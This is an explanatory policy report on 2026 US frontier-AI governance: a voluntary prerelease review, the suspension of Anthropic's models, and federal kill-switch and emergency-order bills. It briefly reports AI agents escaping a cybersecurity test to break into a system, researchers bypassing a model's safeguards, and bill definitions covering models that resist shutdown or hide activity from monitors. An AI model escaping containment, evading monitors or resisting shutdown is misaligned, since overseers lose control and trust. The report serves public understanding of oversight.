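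The review doesn't set a standard that models must meet. Even if the NSA finds that a model is very good at hacking, the order doesn't authorise anyone to block it. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new model.

This clause is weaker protection than it looks. It limits what officials can do under that section but not under other laws. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue for a breach of the clause. And a president can replace an executive order at any time. Just Security argued that the clause conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing or new statute, and courts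 would quickly have blocked an attempt. That is a good argument against a general permit system created by executive order, but it does not rule out using an existing statute against one company's model, which happened ten days later.

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so the order covers fewer dangers than most company frameworks do. Dunmore, whose model helps a chemistry student make a nerve agent, could ignore the process. The order also does not require developers to have a safety framework to take part, and nobody checks whether they have followed one.

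The order still resembles company practice in two respects. It selects models by their capabilities, as the frameworks do, whereas the laws in California, New York and Illinois use computing power and revenue. Its trusted partners also resemble those in Project Glasswing and in OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. But companies publish their thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them, while the order's threshold is secret and the NSA's director makes that decision.

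The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme misses dangerous models if major developers decline to join. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

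### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration because it had refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 27 February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another.

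In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a restricted group. Soon afterwards Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the government had cited national security authorities without detailing its concern. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

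The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of technology with military uses. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the directive covered foreigners living in America. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls were still a poor fit, because they normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but the bureau cited no prohibited use and cut off a whole class of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that other companies now needed to consider checking their users' nationality.

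Anthropic objected that other released models could already do what the researchers had shown, and that cyber defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government's account is less well documented. Politico quoted an unnamed senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" and claimed the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

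On 26 June the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, and the Atlantic Council complains that this leaves the next company in trouble with no guidance.

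No safety framework played a part in the government's action. Anthropic had decided under its own policy that Fable 5 was fit to release. The government acted on a report from outside researchers, and it did not cite a threshold in Anthropic's policy or accuse the company of breaking a promise. Its new voluntary review could not have handled the case because the agencies had not finished designing it. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but the agreement gave it no power to restrict a model, so the department used a law that did.

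The suspension was a use of stop power, since Anthropic had released the models without asking anyone for approval. The settlement was closer to a licence, because after 30 June Anthropic needed the government's approval for each organisation that wanted Mythos 5 and had promised to coordinate on unreleased models.

Anthropic said the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An opponent of licensing can fairly hold that against the company, because it was asking Congress for a statutory version of the power that had just cost it nineteen days of sales.

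### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the administration's request it launched the model that day only for a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. The company said it did not think this kind of government process "should become the long-term default".

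Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like notification. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, and *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes officials approving access customer by customer. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI waited about twelve days, less than the order's 30, but the order's process did not exist yet, so OpenAI could not have opted into it.

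Later that month, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations got early access to new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is accurate if "approval" means a formal decision that a company is legally required to wait for, but otherwise it is hard to reconcile with the reports about GPT-5.6.

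### Rules the public cannot read

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* (tportal), citing Axios, reported that the criteria for covered models would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

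The framework was still secret in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models had mostly missed the preview. This unequal access supports the charge of regulatory capture better than most arguments about state laws do, because a company that knows the criteria can plan its release dates around them, while a rival has to guess. The White House replied to such complaints that it was working with many more companies than the best-known three. So far, the review has mainly hurt the leaders, since the government held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic and no start-up was in a comparable position.

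Secrecy also makes individual reviews hard to judge. The benchmark is meant for models like OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated Critical for cybersecurity in September. But without knowing the criteria, outsiders cannot tell how strict a government review of Astra was, or how much the government's wishes shaped the release.

The government's requests have also gone beyond the steps in the order. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The order lets developers and officials choose early partners together but doesn't mention a government veto over foreign ones. In October Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was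 still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework forbids sharing models with other governments.

### The accord of 29 September

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump announced a second voluntary arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that asks each company to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* noted that it creates no enforceable federal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". (On the same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and CAISI has since become CAISSI.)

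The accord repeats on a federal scale what companies were already promising in their frameworks, and it gives the government no role in releases. Illinois goes further, because from 2028 its law will fine large developers that skip their annual audit. AP reported in November that the administration still had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. There was little steady progress from promises to permits, since officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6 in June, but by September the president was asking the same companies for "tremendous self-policing".

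Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, which took a more threatening tone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as his deputy. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It did not specify the consequences.

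By its meeting on 12 November, the task force preferred incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that officials recommended that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months to encourage reporting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael discussed progress on national reporting standards. Companies' participation in testing new models before release remained voluntary.

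### The case for calling it a licence

Conner made the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that the steps together created one, because the president now sets the standards that new models must meet and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic show every other company what could happen if it refuses a request, and that OpenAI understood this when it agreed, two weeks later, to hold back GPT-5.6.

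He also describes how a president could abuse such a system. Without public rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to prove.

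People with very different politics agree with Conner. When Trump signed the order, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". By 26 June, the same author considered the prediction correct and wrote in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in one company after another without clear rules.

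| | A licence | The June order on paper | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | The developer must have it | The developer does not need it | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to a broad launch |
| Power to refuse | The authority has it | Nobody has it | Officials restricted who could use GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 |
| Power to withdraw | The authority has it | Nobody has it | The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline under export law |
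| Criteria | Usually public | Classified benchmark | The White House will not publish them |
| Appeal | Usually available | None | Anthropic negotiated in private |

The table supports the critics on the substance, because for about a month two companies could not release their best models widely unless officials agreed, as under a licence. The arrangement also lacked safeguards that licensing systems normally have. A drug company knows which studies the FDA wants and can challenge a refusal, but Anthropic had neither advantage, and its business customers lost a product overnight. The Atlantic Council's proposals would add some of these safeguards: published criteria, a written finding of harm before an emergency order, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence.

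The licensing label fits less well outside those few weeks. Officials did not claim that the law required OpenAI to wait, and they approached only companies whose models worried them. A developer with an ordinary model needed nobody's consent. Dunmore could still release its model without breaking any federal rule, though an official who learned about the nerve agent might send it an export-control letter the next day. The United States therefore has a voluntary review backed by a government power to stop releases at short notice. This combination worked like a licence for particular models in June and July, and it could do so again.

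The administration had repealed the only federal reporting duty for frontier models and opposed new regulation, so when a model alarmed officials, they had no statute written for the purpose and used export law instead. None of this came from lawmakers copying a safety framework and tightening it. The episode counts against opposing modest AI laws on the ground that they lead to licensing, because the closest thing to licensing in America appeared where there was no AI law.

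### Whether developers could say no

The review would look voluntary in practice if a developer with a covered model declined it, released the model on its own schedule and suffered no reprisal. Another sign would be a company taking part and then releasing its model even though officials wanted more time. Punishment for refusing, or companies routinely waiting for approval that the order doesn't require, would be a clear sign that the review is not voluntary.

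OpenAI delayed a planned launch and complained about it in public, which is evidence of waiting. There is no comparable example of a company refusing and going unpunished. The closest case to a refusal is Anthropic, which the White House official claimed would not cooperate on 12 June. The government cut off two of its models that day. The claim is weak evidence about the review itself because nobody has said what officials were asking for. They may have wanted an urgent fix to a security problem, and a government with no interest in licensing might do the same.

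Michael later said, as vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Cato compares this to jawboning, which means using threats to get a promise that the government couldn't legally demand. It adds that much of what people do with AI is protected speech, and that officials could use the same pressure against a model they thought "too woke". A company that hears such a remark from a senior official will treat a request for early access as close to an order, regardless of section 3(c).

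The next good test of the review may not come soon. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most involved in it, were both choosing to hold back new models, so neither has an occasion to defy the government over one.

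## Bills in Congress that would let the government stop a model

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a company's AI model. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security. Congress has passed neither, so officials who want to stop a model must still rely on older laws, as they did against Anthropic in June.

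LegiScan's *US HB9925* dates the FRONTIER Act to 23 July, and the bill's text carries a drafting stamp from the day before. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, but that date probably belongs to an earlier discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released the draft that month with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

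### What the FRONTIER Act takes from company frameworks

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework with risk thresholds, security for model weights, and a way of deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Most of this repeats California's SB 53. The annual outside audit requirement is worded almost exactly like Illinois's, and the registration rule like New York's, though the fine for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day instead of New York's $1,000. The bill adopts company practice as the states had already changed it, by adding a compulsory audit and a register.

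The revenue threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the act would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little.

SB 53 lets a company decide what goes in its framework. The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security set minimum requirements and review them every year. If filters had to block at least 99 of every 100 nerve-agent requests, Dunmore could no longer lower its promise to 90.

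The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". California's SB 813 uses the same name, but here the federal government would license the auditors, and hiring one would be mandatory for these developers. The auditor would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus proposed much the same test to the Senate in 2023 as a condition for getting a licence.

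The auditor would report at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or meant to do, and the auditor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Auditors would have a strong reason to be cautious, because they could lose their own licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

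None of this requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Dunmore could publish its report, including the nerve-agent result, and release the model the same morning. But the power to set minimum requirements could bring the act close to licensing without another vote in Congress. An under secretary might require every framework to include a promise not to release a model until the auditor is satisfied. Developers must follow their frameworks, and the attorney general can ask a court to make them, so the auditor could block a release. The text doesn't clearly rule out such a rule, but a court might well decide that the act doesn't allow it, since Congress would have written a separate procedure for stopping models.

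Under another clause, the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the heavier duties to smaller companies.

### The emergency order

Under the separate procedure, an emergency order, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harms, which are close to those in SB 53, are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The order doesn't depend on whether the model has crossed one of its developer's own thresholds or the developer has broken its framework.

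The secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. It then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, and a decision must follow within 30 days. The order lasts at most 45 days. Until it lapses, courts may review it only on a claim that the act itself is unconstitutional.

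To keep the model suspended longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the suspension continues during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Defying the order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

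Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days in June, so a single provisional order could have covered the whole period. Anthropic would have received a statement of reasons and could have asked for a hearing, but a judge would not have heard its case in that time.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the method the Commerce Department used in June. The federal government, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, and a developer could sue over any other kind of action. Of all the bills, this one gives developers the most protection against informal licensing. The Anthropic affair probably influenced the clause, since Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the government's action. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of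 the reason for limiting a model. An official who cited espionage or foreign access instead could argue that the old powers still applied.

### Kill switches

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would apply only after the homeland security secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding something it was doing from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They would also include unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

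The secretary could then order the company to cut off users, stop running the model or shut it down. The bill's list of actions does not include stopping a training run. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a final order as under the FRONTIER Act. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

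Dunmore's model would not trigger this act on Monday, because the student asked for the help and nobody has died. It might well meet the FRONTIER Act's test, which covers chemical weapons help that is not publicly available.

Companies would also have to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, a requirement similar to one in California's SB 1047. The federal bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, but the secretary would have to revisit those definitions every year.

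Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has proposed a milder bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

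### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Three senators were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised its terms from a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court.

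By mid-September the negotiators had published no text. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A judgement that a model is unsafe |
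| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The government, with details unsettled |
| Courts | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, within 60 days | Federal court |
| State law | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | No override | Overrides state AI laws |
| Whether release waits for approval | No | No | Depends on the final terms |

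The Senate version would be a licence if developers had to submit their models and wait for the result. Otherwise, it would only let the government stop a model. A licence would be an odd result for Cruz, whose 2025 question about prior approval led Altman to call it "disastrous".

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would leave the decision to stop a model to a federal judge. The bill's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This is close to SB 53's threshold and far below the thousands of deaths that Anthropic had in mind in its 2023 policy, so even a company with a framework did not take its legal threshold from that framework.

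A judge would normally hear the developer before stopping a model, but under the FRONTIER Act the order comes first and the court hearing weeks later. If the government has to go to court to block a release, delay helps the developer, so the draft is not a licence in that respect. The testing rules matter more, because a law that made release depend on a passing result would come close to a licence even if a private body ran the test. Lau and colleagues note that Amodei answered Trump's executive order in June by proposing mandatory third-party testing.

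### The bills nearest to a licence

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme for the most powerful systems within 90 days. Developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would also have to hand over code, model weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for not complying at $1 million a day or more.

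A developer such as Dunmore would therefore have to let the government test its model before releasing it, but could release it even after a bad result, at least on the reading of Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), which found that the bill gives the department no authority to regulate developers or their systems. The two senators' 2023 framework was stricter.

The same commentary makes almost exactly the drift argument about this bill. It calls the duty to hand over information or face penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly "morph into an active regulatory effort". The bill gives this some support, because the department would also have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year, written by the officials already running the tests. But the summaries of the bill mention no duty to write a framework, and its drafters wanted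 licensing before any company had published one. If the bill led to licensing, the frameworks would have had little to do with it.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, planned to introduce the Secure A.I. Development Act on 21 July 2026, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. This is much closer to a licence than New York's register, because developers must file for the model itself, before release. But the government would have no power to refuse, so Dunmore could release its model on the 22nd day.

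Like company frameworks, Warner's definition of a frontier model is based on what the model can do. The U.S. Senate (2026) text covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no computing-power threshold, so someone has to test a model, or at least judge its abilities, to know whether the bill covers it.

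In September Cruz blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board, which would have allowed 45 days of access to a model before release. This access would have been compulsory, and longer than the 30 days in Trump's voluntary review. But unless the board could also refuse a release, the developer would only have to wait. A Republican objection also stopped Warner's AI safety bill on the Senate floor, but Warner promised to keep pushing it, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

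Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public. A ban is stricter than a licence because no developer can get approval for a banned model. Whether other models would need a licence would depend on the agency's powers. If it had to approve each new model once the pause ended, developers would need a licence to train, which none of the other bills requires.

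The definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, break into secure systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the AI down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into a secure system. The ban might cover some existing models unless a model has to meet several of the criteria together.

Ro Khanna, a Californian Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. It would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy "unauthorized systems", which suggests that someone would have to authorise a system before its deployment.

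### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The auditing category includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model. No state could therefore create a licence for frontier models on safety grounds. An opponent of licensing might prefer this bill to no bill, because Illinois and New York could otherwise turn their registers into licences with a short amendment.

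The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill's wording is less definite. It prohibits "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a duty already in its law isn't new.

The three areas don't include shutdown duties or duties of care, so the kill switches that Newsom and Hochul were considering in September seem to fall outside them. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, would also fall outside them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue, since the act doesn't affect general business law.

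The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate model development, but only for three years. Lau and colleagues report that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised it. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower and has no end date.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 produced the bills

Something other than the frameworks may have prompted these bills. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the two congressmen as acting in light of the disclosure. On 6 August Lieu said that hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year.

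The text of the Kill Switch Act weakens this explanation. Its drafting stamp is dated 13 July, before the break-in was public, so Lieu and Moran had already written it. The bill also does not clearly cover the break-in, because it counts only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, but sponsors responding to the incident would surely have covered it more clearly. The incident seems to have brought the bill attention and urgency but had little effect on its content.

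The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July. Its part on emergency orders runs about sixteen pages and has its own rules for hearings, renewals, appeals and notice to Congress, so it probably wasn't all written in the few days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft of 2 June, already contains the FRONTIER Act's standard for acceptable risk. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after that draft, so its action had more time than OpenAI's disclosure to influence the part on emergency orders.

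The FRONTIER Act covers the break-in better than the Kill Switch Act. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on a forum, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. It adds that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The Act would have required a report of the break-in within 72 hours, but an emergency order would still have required a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

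Before July 2026, several federal proposals would have given the government much less than the power to stop a model. The U.S. House's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules for disclosing training data and algorithms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a duty of care for chatbot developers, as MeriTalk reported. In June a House Republican introduced a bill on reporting serious safety failures, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Stronger proposals included Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the previous Congress, which would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department.

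After July, the government's power to stop a model became central to the debate. Both House bills included it, and the Senate talks covered it too. Separately, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, and Trahan proposed something similar.

Cruz's change of position is the best evidence that events mattered. In January 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) described his SANDBOX Act as part of a movement to remove constraints on AI. By September he was negotiating a government power to block model releases. Company frameworks existed throughout, so they can't explain the timing. The suspension of Anthropic's models, the break-ins and a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings all came between January and September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*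 (Gold, 2026) reported that the researcher's warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

Public opinion probably helped, though the evidence is less direct. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combines AI with data centres, and many people who object to a data centre are thinking about electricity bills or water, so the poll does not show that voters wanted the government to have the power to stop models.

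The incidents and the frameworks may also have led to the stop powers together. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cited the break-in as evidence that safety could not rest on voluntary commitments alone. Volokh's example of a weakly enforced ban is similar, in that people who see a mild rule fail ask for a harsher one. On this account, the frameworks contributed to the stop powers by disappointing lawmakers. Lawmakers copied the duties to write, publish, follow and audit a framework, but not the stop powers.

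### Advocates, companies and opponents

Advocates of stricter rules want the government to set the standards, as a coalition argued in a letter of 16 September. The FRONTIER Act would go further in that direction than any state law, because officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the auditors. But companies would still write their own frameworks above that minimum, and private auditors would do most of the judging. Moran, who supports the kill switch bill, said that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to Lieu's office.

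The companies want a federal law more than they did in 2024, partly because it could replace the state laws. OpenAI's June plan included the override, the framework and the annual audit that are now in the FRONTIER Act, but no government veto. By September, Lehane wanted governments to set thresholds for when development should slow or stop. Anthropic accepts a power to stop models but wants a judge to hold it. Asking for emergency orders would be an odd way for these companies to protect themselves from competitors, since they build the models that officials are most likely to stop.

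Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad and came too early. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee first study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection about breadth applies more to Warner's definition, which has no computing or cost threshold, than to the two House bills, which cover only models above one.

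### After the November elections

Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that Cruz and Klobuchar had no agreed bill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Earlier that month, Semafor's sources had described the bill they were negotiating as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Crowell & Moring wrote on 18 November that Congress might pass limits on chip exports in that session, but did not list a frontier safety bill as a possibility.

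Democrats won majorities in both houses, so Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January, and Warner may become chair of the Intelligence Committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. To enact a bill, a Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November but had not left committee. It is due for a rewrite, so its provisions on emergency orders and on overriding state law may change. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been in committee since September 2025. Lieu plans to keep pushing the Kill Switch Act.

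Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for companies that break them. His proposal is closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53, which Newsom signed.
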